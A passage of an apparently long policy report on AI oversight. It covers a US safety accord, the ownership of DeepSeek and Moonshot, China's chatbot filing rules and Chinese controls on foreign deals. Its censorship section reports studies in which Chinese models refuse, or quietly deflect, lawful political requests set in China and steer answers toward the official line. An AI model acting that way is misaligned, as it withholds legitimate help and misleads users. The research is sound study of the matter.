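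The government's best option in that week is probably to phone the developer. Officials could ask for a delay, as they did with GPT-5.6, and the developer would remember the Fable 5 shutdown. This works only if officials know about the danger. Under the accord, reports go no further than the company's board, so a company could keep every promise and still launch on Monday without telling the government.

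An embedded evaluator might be the only outsider who knew. OpenAI could also ask the evaluator to delay its report. Even a prompt report might appear after the launch, when attackers already had access to the model.

If a model's dangerous ability is biological, the order's 30-day scheme does not apply, because its threshold measures only hacking. The accord covers biological and chemical risks, as did CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6, but in neither case can the people who find a danger stop the release.

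### Self-policing and mandatory testing

Critics of the accord object that companies with billions of dollars at stake in a launch should not make the final decision on whether it is safe. They gained an example on the day of the signing, when The New York Times reported, according to Basu, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A team like the one in the accord's second layer can find a problem without getting the company to act on it. The board committee is supposed to prevent this, but its members depend on the company for much of their information.

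The auditors have a conflict of interest too, since the companies hire them. Accounting firms have the same conflict, but American law sets professional standards for their audits and punishes false accounts. No comparable rules apply to AI auditors under the accord.

Defenders of self-policing reply that a licensing agency would be slow, and that American developers would lose ground to Chinese ones. How much ground they would lose depends on how long a review lasts. If the American lead is still about seven months, a fixed 30-day wait would cut the lead in released products by roughly a seventh. The lead in research would shrink less, because developers could keep training the next model while officials tested the last one. A review with no time limit would do much more damage.

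Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, makes a related argument about the June interventions. He warned that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models", Tom's Hardware reported. This is a strong objection to Lutnick's methods, but a licensing law with published criteria and a firm deadline would address most of it.

Another worry is regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain so much influence over the regulator that it serves them. Large developers can afford lawyers and months of testing, and might welcome licensing rules that a small competitor could not meet. But a voluntary system can also be captured. The six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set industry standards, and the largest developers helped review the government's secret testing rules at a meeting in August. Some smaller companies also attended,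 but critics feared that the government was deciding who got a head start, according to Nolan (2026). Outsiders can read a public licensing rule to see whom it favours, but they cannot do the same with secret testing rules.

A better argument against licensing is that officials could use it to punish companies they dislike, which is a serious concern given the administration's treatment of Anthropic. But the present arrangement already carries this danger because, as critics told Roytburg and Nolan, officials can press a company to delay a model without publishing criteria or offering an appeal. Courts could review the refusal of a license more easily than a phone call from a cabinet secretary.

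Members of Congress have proposed several alternatives. Representative Lori Trahan is a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. She argues that it "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", and not inside the national security apparatus. The Congressional Research Service lists two more:

- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require an evaluation of certain AI models before deployment.
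- A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 sets out transparency and assessment frameworks, along with security testing of frontier models.

The accord itself leaves room for such laws, since its signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to codify their commitments.

Mandatory testing differs from licensing. A law can require a developer to test a model, give the government the result, or pass the test before releasing the model. If the law required only the test, the developer in the hospital example could comply by running it and still launch the following Monday.

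## Who owns and funds DeepSeek and Moonshot

The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot each hold more than half of their company's main Chinese business, and public bodies hold much smaller stakes. DeepSeek took state money in both of its 2026 funding rounds, but nearly all of that money came without voting rights. If the party-state directs these companies, it does so mainly by means other than ownership.

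### Reading a Chinese share register

Chinese companies have to register their shareholders, so anyone can look up the shareholders of DeepSeek's operating company in Hangzhou or Moonshot's in Beijing. These shareholders are often funds or partnerships with owners of their own. Many developers also started with a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, and that company files nothing in China.

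WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) uses a method called look-through, which traces each shareholder back to the people or public bodies behind it and multiplies the stakes along the way. If a city government owns half of a fund that owns 10 percent of a developer, the city's look-through stake is 5 percent. The city gets 5 percent of the profits but may have no say in how the developer is run, because the fund's manager usually casts the fund's votes.

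### DeepSeek's first round

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 as the AI arm of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and took no outside money until 2026. In May, Fortune reported that the "Big Fund", a state fund that finances China's chipmakers, was leading DeepSeek's first funding round.

The completed round was much less of a state investment. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to a June report by the American news site The Information, relayed in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026). Liang put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The state's direct contribution was 1 billion yuan, about 2 percent of the total, from the National AI Industry Investment Fund.

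The state fund got better terms than the private investors. It bought voting shares in DeepSeek directly and can sell them at any time. The private investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They have no votes in DeepSeek and cannot sell for five years, though they receive financial information and have priority in later funding rounds. Liang's team also insisted on knowing who was behind every fund that invested.

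A filing in July supports this account. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) lists two new shareholders: the national AI fund with 0.28 percent and the investors' partnership with 8.52 percent. Tencent held just over a third of the partnership, CATL and an affiliate about a sixth, and the retailer JD.com and the games company NetEase about a tenth each. These fractions match the reported sums if outsiders put about 30 billion yuan into the partnership. A register does not show voting terms, but the state fund appears on it directly and the other investors do not.

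The Big Fund was not among the new shareholders. It helped set up the national AI fund in 2025, which may explain the earlier report.

### DeepSeek's second round

DeepSeek changed its register again on November 17, 2026. *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (川观新闻, 2026) reports the new percentages. The filing also lists how much new capital each shareholder subscribed, so the earlier percentages can be calculated.

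| Shareholder | After the first round | After the second round | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 60.2% | 49.7% | A partnership, mostly Liang's |
| Liang Wenfeng | 31.0% | 25.6% | The founder |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | None | 17.3% | Second-round investors |
| Hangzhou Chengli | 8.5% | 7.0% | First-round investors |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.28% | 0.39% | The state |

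In August, WireScreen put Liang's direct and indirect share of DeepSeek at 81.6 percent. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts it at 67.42 percent after the second round. Liang does not seem to have sold any of his stake, because the 21.1 percent increase in DeepSeek's registered capital is enough to dilute 81.6 percent to about 67.4 percent.

Liang lost almost no control. He owns 99 percent of Hangzhou Chengce, the company that manages both investor partnerships. Chengce contributed only 0.0001 percent of the newer partnership's capital, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). That is a few thousand yuan, but the managing partner of a limited partnership makes the decisions however little it has paid in. Liang's own shares and the two partnerships give him 49.9 percent of DeepSeek's votes. If he also controls Ningbo Cheng'en, as his large interest in it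 suggests, he has 99.6 percent and the national AI fund has the rest.

DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised. In early October, Bloomberg reported at least $12 billion and CNBC as much as $15 billion, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put the round at nearly $16 billion. The figures differ mostly because the round was growing. Its target rose from 50 billion yuan to 100 billion and finally to about 105.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

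The filings show contributions of only 3.4 billion yuan to the new partnership, well below the last figure. This sum is probably an accounting unit and not the price, because it is almost exactly 1,000 times the capital the partnership holds in DeepSeek. The investors' percentages are better evidence. 杨 (2026) lists all 31 in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. If the partnership's total was about 104.5 billion yuan, Tencent's 9.5653 percent comes to 10 billion, China Mobile's 7.6522 percent to 8 billion and China Telecom's 2.8696 percent to 3 billion. Most of the other stakes also come to round sums, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Adding the national AI fund's new shares, worth about 1 billion yuan at the reported valuation, gives 105.5 billion.

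The round has therefore closed, in the sense that the investors are on the registers. But a subscription in a Chinese filing is a commitment to pay, so it does not show that all the cash has arrived.

State money was far more important in this round than in the first. China Mobile, China Telecom and a fund linked to the insurer China Life, all with state-owned parents, account for about 16 billion yuan. Investment arms of the brokerages CITIC Securities and CICC, which also have state-controlled parents, bring the total to about 26 billion. Together with the national AI fund, these investors account for roughly a quarter of the round. Counting stakes held through intermediaries, they own about 4.7 percent of DeepSeek. The true figure could be higher, since some of the venture funds in the round may also manage public money, or lower, since the brokerages have private shareholders too.

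These state-owned companies did not get the same terms as the national AI fund. Like Tencent, they invested through Liang's partnership. One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest this way, a person involved told 杨. Others asked for better terms through their fund managers and were told the terms were not negotiable. These accounts are anonymous, but they are consistent with the register, which still lists the national AI fund as the only outside investor holding shares directly.

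### Moonshot's indirect public owners

Going by its shareholder register, Moonshot looks entirely private. The Beijing company had 13 direct shareholders in August 2026, and none was a government body. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, held 51.8 percent, and the rest belonged to Tencent, investment funds, partnerships and individuals.

WireScreen found 18 government bodies behind those shareholders, with a combined indirect stake of 18.1 percent. The national pension reserve, the National Council for Social Security Fund, had the largest share at 7.4 percent. Shenzhen's finance bureau had 2.7 percent, the central agency that oversees state-owned companies had 1.3 percent, and the city government of Yangzhou had 1 percent. A district office had the smallest share at 0.1 percent.

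The public stake in Moonshot is much larger than the one in DeepSeek, but it is a poor measure of state control. The pension reserve invests mainly to pay future pensions, and Yangzhou and Shenzhen have no obvious reason to act together. All of them invested through funds or partnerships, so they probably cannot vote on Moonshot's affairs themselves. WireScreen also found that state enterprises hold 4.5 percent and government guidance funds hold 3.6 percent, but it does not add these to the 18.1 percent. Adding them could count the same money twice.

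The calculation also covers only the Beijing company. Press reports put Alibaba's stake in Moonshot anywhere from about 15 to 36 percent, and the company has confirmed neither figure. If private investors hold large stakes through a company abroad, the public share of the whole group could be well below 18.1 percent. A Hong Kong listing, which Moonshot is reportedly preparing for, would settle this, because the prospectus would have to cover the group.

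### Tencent's stakes in its competitors

Tencent has invested in all five independent developers that WireScreen examined: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. Alibaba has invested in three of them and is the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax, with a 12.6 percent stake. Tencent and Alibaba also build frontier models, so they are financing competitors.

Tencent's stakes in the two partnerships amount to about 4 percent of DeepSeek. WireScreen's August records also attribute 1.7 and 1.0 percent of DeepSeek to two of Tencent's founders personally. Together, the founders' holdings are close to Tencent's whole stake at the time and may well be the same shares, since Chinese internet companies often hold domestic investments through firms registered in their founders' names.

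Tencent could in theory pass on the state's wishes to all five companies, since it has a great deal to lose from a conflict with regulators. But it has no votes at DeepSeek and cannot outvote the founder of MiniMax, who held 72.1 percent of the votes when the company listed in January. Tencent probably has more influence through the cloud services and access to customers it provides.

### How the state and the party can influence a private company

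Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data reported by Fortune. Many of these investors are guidance funds, which combine public and private money and invest it in industries the government wants to develop.

PitchBook's figure counts deals and doesn't measure how much money government-linked investors put in or how many votes they hold. DeepSeek's first round would count as one government-linked deal, although 98 percent of the money came from other sources. The figure shows that founders now regularly have public investors, but it doesn't show that those investors have any control.

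Some state shareholders do get a say in company strategy. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes how state-owned China Mobile bought into iFlytek, a speech-recognition company. China Mobile held about 12 percent by 2021. iFlytek set up a strategy committee that advises on major investments and research priorities and must include a director nominated by China Mobile. By contrast, China Mobile's 8 billion yuan bought only about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek, and the reported terms include no votes or board seat.

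A golden share, like the one Washington holds in US Steel, gives the state more power for less money. In China it is formally called a "special management share", and the party first proposed it in 2013 for state-owned media companies that were being restructured. The stake is often 1 percent and can bring a board seat and a veto over investments and senior appointments. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, has bought such stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba.

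The national AI fund directly owns 0.39 percent of DeepSeek. The stake resembles a golden share in being tiny, direct and voting, but under the reported terms it has only ordinary votes, too few to block any decision. Direct ownership may be more useful for inspecting the company, because Chinese company law lets a direct shareholder in a company of DeepSeek's type read the minutes of its meetings and ask to see its accounts, however small the stake.

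The Communist Party can have an organisation inside a company without owning shares in it. The party's constitution requires a cell in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for the cell's activities. DeepSeek and Moonshot very probably have enough members, but share registers do not record party cells, and WireScreen and Cheng and Lim do not report one at either company. The influence of cells varies. A cell may do little more than organise study sessions, or its secretary may attend management meetings.

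The party-state can also influence companies through personal ties. Cheng and Lim cite a study of China's 100 largest private companies in which only five founders or controllers had no formal ties to the party-state. The heads of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have all held positions in national political bodies. Such ties may be less common among AI specialists. According to WireScreen, seven of the 52 leading figures in Chinese AI on a February 2025 list were party members, and only one of the seven was a chief executive.

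The remaining channels of state influence are commercial: lending and purchasing. State-owned banks dominate lending in China and can refuse a loan or call one in, but this matters little to DeepSeek while it has more than 150 billion yuan from investors. State purchases could matter more. Many local governments have used DeepSeek's open-weight models since early 2025, but they can run them without paying the company, which limits their influence as customers.

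Computing power is probably the most effective of these channels, because chips are scarce. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek and Moonshot work under tighter limits than large companies such as Alibaba. China Mobile and China Telecom run large data centres. No public contract shows that DeepSeek rents much of its computing power from them, but a developer that did would find it hard to ignore the state.

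| Channel | DeepSeek | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| State investment funds | Documented: 0.39%, held directly | Documented: stakes behind other shareholders |
| Board seats for the state | Not in the reported terms | Not documented |
| Golden share | Not in the reported terms | Not documented |
| Party cell | Presumed | Presumed |
| Bank credit | Presumed, with little need for it | Presumed |
| State orders | Use by local governments, often without payment | Presumed |
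| Computing power | Two state telecom companies are investors; supply presumed | Presumed |

Investment is the only channel that the filings document at both companies. Most of the other channels would not appear in a share register even if they were strong.

### State firms in all but name

Many observers regard Chinese AI companies as effectively state firms because, as The Cairo Review argues, Beijing can direct them without owning them. For example, China's economic planning agency reportedly told Moonshot in April 2026 not to accept American investment without permission, and it did not need to own shares in the company to do so.

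Cheng and Lim argue that this view understates the role of private decisions. They studied 15 companies that the government has named as AI "national champions" and found that the state owned an average of 6.17 percent. Ten had no state shareholders. Founders usually ran the daily business, and local governments relied more on subsidies and tax breaks than on orders. Companies also helped shape the rules that apply to them. Government contracts restricted how companies could use public data, so many used other data. This contradicts the idea that the state gives its favoured companies everything they need.

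The study is a limited guide to the frontier. The government chose its 15 companies between 2017 and 2019, so they do not include DeepSeek or Moonshot, and the ownership figures date from December 2024. The average state stake also depends heavily on the camera maker Hikvision, which is 41.6 percent state-owned. Without Hikvision, the average falls to 3.6 percent, which strengthens the argument about ownership. But low state ownership does not answer the critics, who already accept that the state rarely owns these companies.

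Cheng and Lim also concede that companies follow state priorities through "internalized awareness of political expectations", without waiting for instructions. Managers who anticipate what officials want have some freedom, but only until they disagree with those officials. Both views can be right about different decisions. Liang evidently chose his investors and set their terms, and even large state-owned companies accepted those terms. He might still obey at once if Beijing told him to withhold a model.

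DeepSeek's planned stock-market listing should provide better evidence. The company has hired CITIC Securities, one of its own investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies, 杨 reports. A prospectus would normally disclose special shareholder rights, large customers, major suppliers, loans and subsidies. If it showed that the national AI fund could veto senior appointments, the fund's 0.39 percent stake would be a golden share in practice. If the fund had only ordinary votes, and private companies provided most of DeepSeek's revenue and computing power, the case for private agency would be much stronger. Officials also have influence over DeepSeek while the listing is pending, since regulators can delay it, as they did with Ant Group's.

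However, a prospectus would not reveal a phone call from an official. A company's response to an open dispute with officials would be better evidence of state control than any filing. At DeepSeek, such a dispute might concern open weights. People close to Liang say he is firmly committed to publishing his models, but officials might one day decide that a model is too valuable or too dangerous to publish.

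## What a Chinese model must pass before release

The state owns only a few percent of DeepSeek, but the company had to file its chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it could lawfully offer it to the Chinese public. DeepSeek was among the 346 services that had completed this procedure by March 31, 2025, according to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). Although the procedure is called a filing, in practice two levels of the regulator review the model, and either can reject it.

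### From application to filing number

The duty to file comes from the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. The duty covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot. The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model or use it internally without filing. Release abroad has its own registration procedure.

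Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained a model and wants to launch a text chatbot called Kapok, in Chinese and English. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes these steps:

1. The company collects a filing form from the provincial office of the CAC.
2. It tests Kapok itself and writes a safety assessment report. It also prepares its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
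3. It gives the provincial office these documents and two kinds of test account, one with its moderation filters switched on and one without them.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If Kapok fails, the company changes the documents or the model and submits them again.
5. The national CAC repeats the review. If Kapok fails at this stage, the company has to file again. If it passes, it receives a filing number, which the CAC publishes.

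The company also has to file Kapok's algorithm in a separate online system, with a public description of how it works. If Kapok ran on a model that another company had already filed, it would need only a registration, without a safety assessment report.

In Beijing, the average filing took two months by February 2026, after the city began offering companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city government gave that figure while advertising its services, and other provinces may be slower. Local governments compete for AI companies, so they have reason to help them complete the filing. A Shanghai district budgeted 1.25 million yuan (about $185,000) to coach companies in filing and test their models, according to its tender, 上海市徐汇区新型工业化推进办公室's *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务* (2025).

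### The pass marks

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, gives the most detailed account of what Kapok has to achieve. The standard took effect on November 1, 2025, and lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

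| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
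| Answers to questions meant to provoke risky output | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent mark for answers are requirements in the main text. The other marks come from an appendix of reference methods. The whole document is formally a recommended standard, but it was written to support filing, so an applicant that ignored the appendix would be taking a considerable risk.

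The 90 percent pass mark is stricter than it sounds. Kapok can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions, but the questions are chosen because they tend to produce bad answers, and the mark applies to the model's output before filtering. If Kapok's filters then catch nine in ten of the bad answers, users will see bad answers to only about 1 percent of the test questions. The company has to train the model itself to avoid forbidden content, because it cannot pass by adding a strict filter to an unrestricted model.

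A model that refused every question about politics would do well on the second-to-last mark but fail the last, because the questions it should answer must include some about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". Kapok therefore has to say something acceptable about the Communist Party.

After approval, the company should update its library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords every week and its test questions every month. It must also monitor what users type and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden content. The standard requires a new in-house assessment after an important update to the model, but it does not itself require the company to wait for a new filing number. Such a wait would seriously burden developers that release several versions a year.

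### Forbidden content, labels and artificial companions

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The party's official list of these values includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, which are too general to test a chatbot on. The standard is more specific and treats content as a violation if it incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image, promotes separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same group of violations includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and harmful false information.

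Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, the Carnegie Endowment reports. They must add a visible label, such as the words "AI-generated", and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The visible label helps people recognise a fake video, and the hidden one can help officials trace its source.

Another set of rules, which took effect on July 15, 2026, covers AI services that imitate a person and form a continuing emotional relationship with the user. The rules do not apply to customer service, work assistants or chatbots that only answer questions, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They would apply to Kapok if the company added a virtual girlfriend. The company would then have to send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office before launching the feature, and another when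 it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services. Providers must not encourage emotional dependence or make it hard to leave a conversation. If a user seems suicidal, the provider must step in and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The rules also repeat the political prohibitions, including the ban on inciting separatism. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and an order to suspend the service would cost a large developer far more.

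### What the models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that censors had removed from social media. They asked most models each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent.

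Some of the answers were worse than a refusal. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models in this part of the study. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A user who knows nothing about Liu might well believe this, but after a refusal would at least have a reason to look him up.

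Besides the filing rules, training on already censored Chinese text could explain why Chinese models refuse. If that were the main cause, the language of the question should matter most, but Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and English questions than between Chinese and American models. The difference between the two countries' models also shrank on 30 less sensitive political questions. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, came out before the Interim Measures took effect. However, one early model from an academic background is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

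A later experiment controls better for the possibility that Chinese models are simply more cautious. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, varying only the place names and the word for the government. They compared ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 with four American models.

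| Explicit refusals, in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. General caution cannot explain that difference. American models were also more reluctant about China, though, so Chinese regulation may not explain the whole difference.

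The four Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests to organise people and 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 42 percent of requests to write criticism of it. Even a rally for the government would be a gathering that the party did not organise. These results match earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could bring people together.

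The models are stricter than this theory predicts, since under it most criticism would be allowed. When asked to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled about 95 percent of the criticism as harmless in this sense, so the strictness does not come from an inability to tell criticism from organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may block too much because letting something through is worse for them than refusing a harmless request. A regulator can punish the first mistake, while the second usually only annoys a customer.

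In Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries was roughly 20 percentage points, compared with 62 in English. Part of the reason is that 23 percent of the models' Chinese answers, compared with 2 percent of their English ones, avoided the request without refusing it, by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified advice. A count of refusals therefore understates how often Chinese users fail to get help.

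American models also show Beijing's influence. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing when researchers questioned them in Chinese than in English, though no Chinese official had reviewed either model. Chinese state media in the training data is a likely cause, and it would affect Chinese models even if the CAC abolished filing.

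### Filters on the server and habits in the weights

A developer can restrict a hosted chatbot by training the model to avoid a subject, which changes the weights, or by putting a separate filter on its servers that blocks the question or the answer. People who download the weights get the trained restriction but not the filter.

The clearest evidence of a server filter comes from sending the same questions to the same model by two routes. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports through Moonshot's own service but answered all 20 through an intermediary. These filters can be crude. In the same tests, three DeepSeek models refused five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai because its annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Such cases were rare, however, and 18 refusals remained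 in nearly 24,000 attempts with Chinese models.

Both kinds of restriction apply to political questions. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested models on factual claims critical of China, for example that the army violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Kimi K3's compliance was 64 percentage points lower on these than on harmless political claims. Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 prompts before the model could answer. Those blocks explain at most 27.5 points of the gap, so the rest must have come from the model.

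The amount of censorship in a model's weights varies a lot, even within one company. *R1dacted* (2025) found strong censorship in DeepSeek's R1 when researchers ran it on their own computers, but Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the same 10,030 prompts. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested another Alibaba model, Qwen3-8B, on different questions and found censorship in 74 percent of cases. The same paper found no outright refusals in the newer Qwen3.5 models, but their answers got the highest possible score for steering towards the official position.

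Answers like this help a model pass the filing tests because they contain nothing forbidden and keep the refusal rate below 5 percent. Whether Alibaba changed its models for this reason is unknown, but the change makes censorship harder to notice because a one-sided history of Taiwan, unlike a refusal, looks like any other answer.

Restrictions in a model's weights can also spread to models distilled from it, as R1's censorship did, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). But anyone with the weights can try to remove the restrictions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that independent groups have edited R1 so that it answers sensitive questions while keeping most of its abilities. Beijing has much firmer control over a chatbot on a Chinese server than over a copy of the same model running abroad.

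### Loosening and tightening

The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle, repeated over several periods since 2017, in which Beijing loosens control when leaders feel behind and tightens it when they feel strong. The economy matters too, because regulation is easier to bear when growth is high.

From 2017 to early 2020, China wanted to catch up in AI and regulated it very little. By 2021, its companies led the world in facial recognition and the economy was growing at 8.4 percent. The government cracked down on technology companies during this period. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 showed that China had fallen behind. Economic growth that year was about 3 percent, and by mid-2023 youth unemployment was above 20 percent. The CAC softened its draft rules for generative AI, and the economic planning agency signed the final version directly after the CAC, which suggests that growth had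 become more important relative to control.

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored the leadership's confidence while the economy was still weak, the first time these two conditions had diverged.

Most of the new rules since then fit a return to control. From April to July 2025, the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. According to the CAC's own report, cited by Pan and Xu, Baichuan gave up questionable data sources during the campaign and the security company 360 improved its blocking of political content. The labelling rules followed in September and the national standard in November. The government added rules on ethics reviews in March 2026 and on artificial companions in July.

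But the number of approved chatbots also rose each year. The CAC recorded 64 filings in 2023, 238 in 2024 and 446 in 2025, or 748 in total, according to the Carnegie Endowment and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 48 services completed the procedure in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). These figures leave out the services that failed, so they don't show whether the regulator became more lenient or simply received more applications.

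The Carnegie researchers' explanation for both developments is that officials approve chatbots faster because they are more confident that companies can control the answers. Officials may also have decided that chatbots are less dangerous than social media, since a forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one person while a post can reach millions.

This makes the theory hard to test on 2025 and 2026. It predicts tighter rules when China's leaders are confident and looser rules when the economy is weak, so almost any mix of tightening and loosening would fit. The companion rules also have a simpler explanation, which is that companion apps had become popular and people were growing dependent on them. A better test may be coming, because the best American models are again well ahead of MiniMax's and Moonshot's on the main independent index. If China's leaders conclude that they are behind,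 the theory predicts fewer or softer rules, as in 2023.

### Ordinary product regulation

Defenders of the system can point out that every country regulates products and that China's rules are unusually clear. An applicant can read most of the pass marks in advance, whereas the tests that define a dangerous model under the American order of June 2026 are classified. Companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu and MiniMax also helped draft the Chinese standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

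Much of the content is ordinary too. Of the 31 risks, 23 concern discrimination, business conduct, personal rights or unreliable answers, and a European regulator would recognise nearly all of them. The limits on virtual partners for children are child-protection measures. The bans on promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred have counterparts in many democracies, even though they belong to the group named after socialist values.

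Unlike the other bans, those on harming the national image, undermining "social stability" and inciting the overthrow of the socialist system mainly protect the party-state. They are a minority of the list, but the standard gives their group more weight. It requires at least 200 blocked keywords for each risk in the socialist values group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but sets no minimum for copyright or privacy. The experiments also suggest that some restrictions protect the party-state rather than users. Refusing to help with a lawful petition in Shanghai does not protect users, and a model that helps with the same petition in Canada can clearly do so safely.

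The same regulator enforces both kinds of rule, and a company cannot release a model that passes only the consumer tests. A chatbot that protected children very well but described Tiananmen honestly would not get a filing number.

The Guangzhou guide lets a rejected company correct its application and file again, but provides no appeal. China's general administrative law lets companies ask a higher authority to reconsider an official decision, or challenge it in court, but it is unclear how much this would help a rejected company. Filing formally records a service rather than licensing it, so a court might not treat a failed filing as a decision it can review. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and the guide sometimes uses its party name. A developer that sued would be challenging a party body over political content, and would need that body's approval again for its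 next service.

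## Chinese limits on foreign buyers and on models leaving the country

In April 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. In October, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and began requiring companies to register before transferring any of them abroad.

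### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as researching a company or planning a trip. The agent launched in March 2025 and relied on other developers' models, including Claude, so Manus was not a frontier developer itself. The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment that spring. Manus then moved its headquarters to Singapore, where it operated through a local company, Butterfly Effect, and dismissed most of its staff in China.

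Meta announced its purchase of Manus in December 2025. It said Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China. Formally, an American company was buying a Singaporean one, and the Chinese government had no obvious role in the deal.

In January 2026, the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment. But the NDRC, which houses the office that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, issued the order to undo the sale. The rules for these reviews, in force since 2021, allow officials to prohibit an investment. If a prohibited deal has already closed, the buyer must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before.

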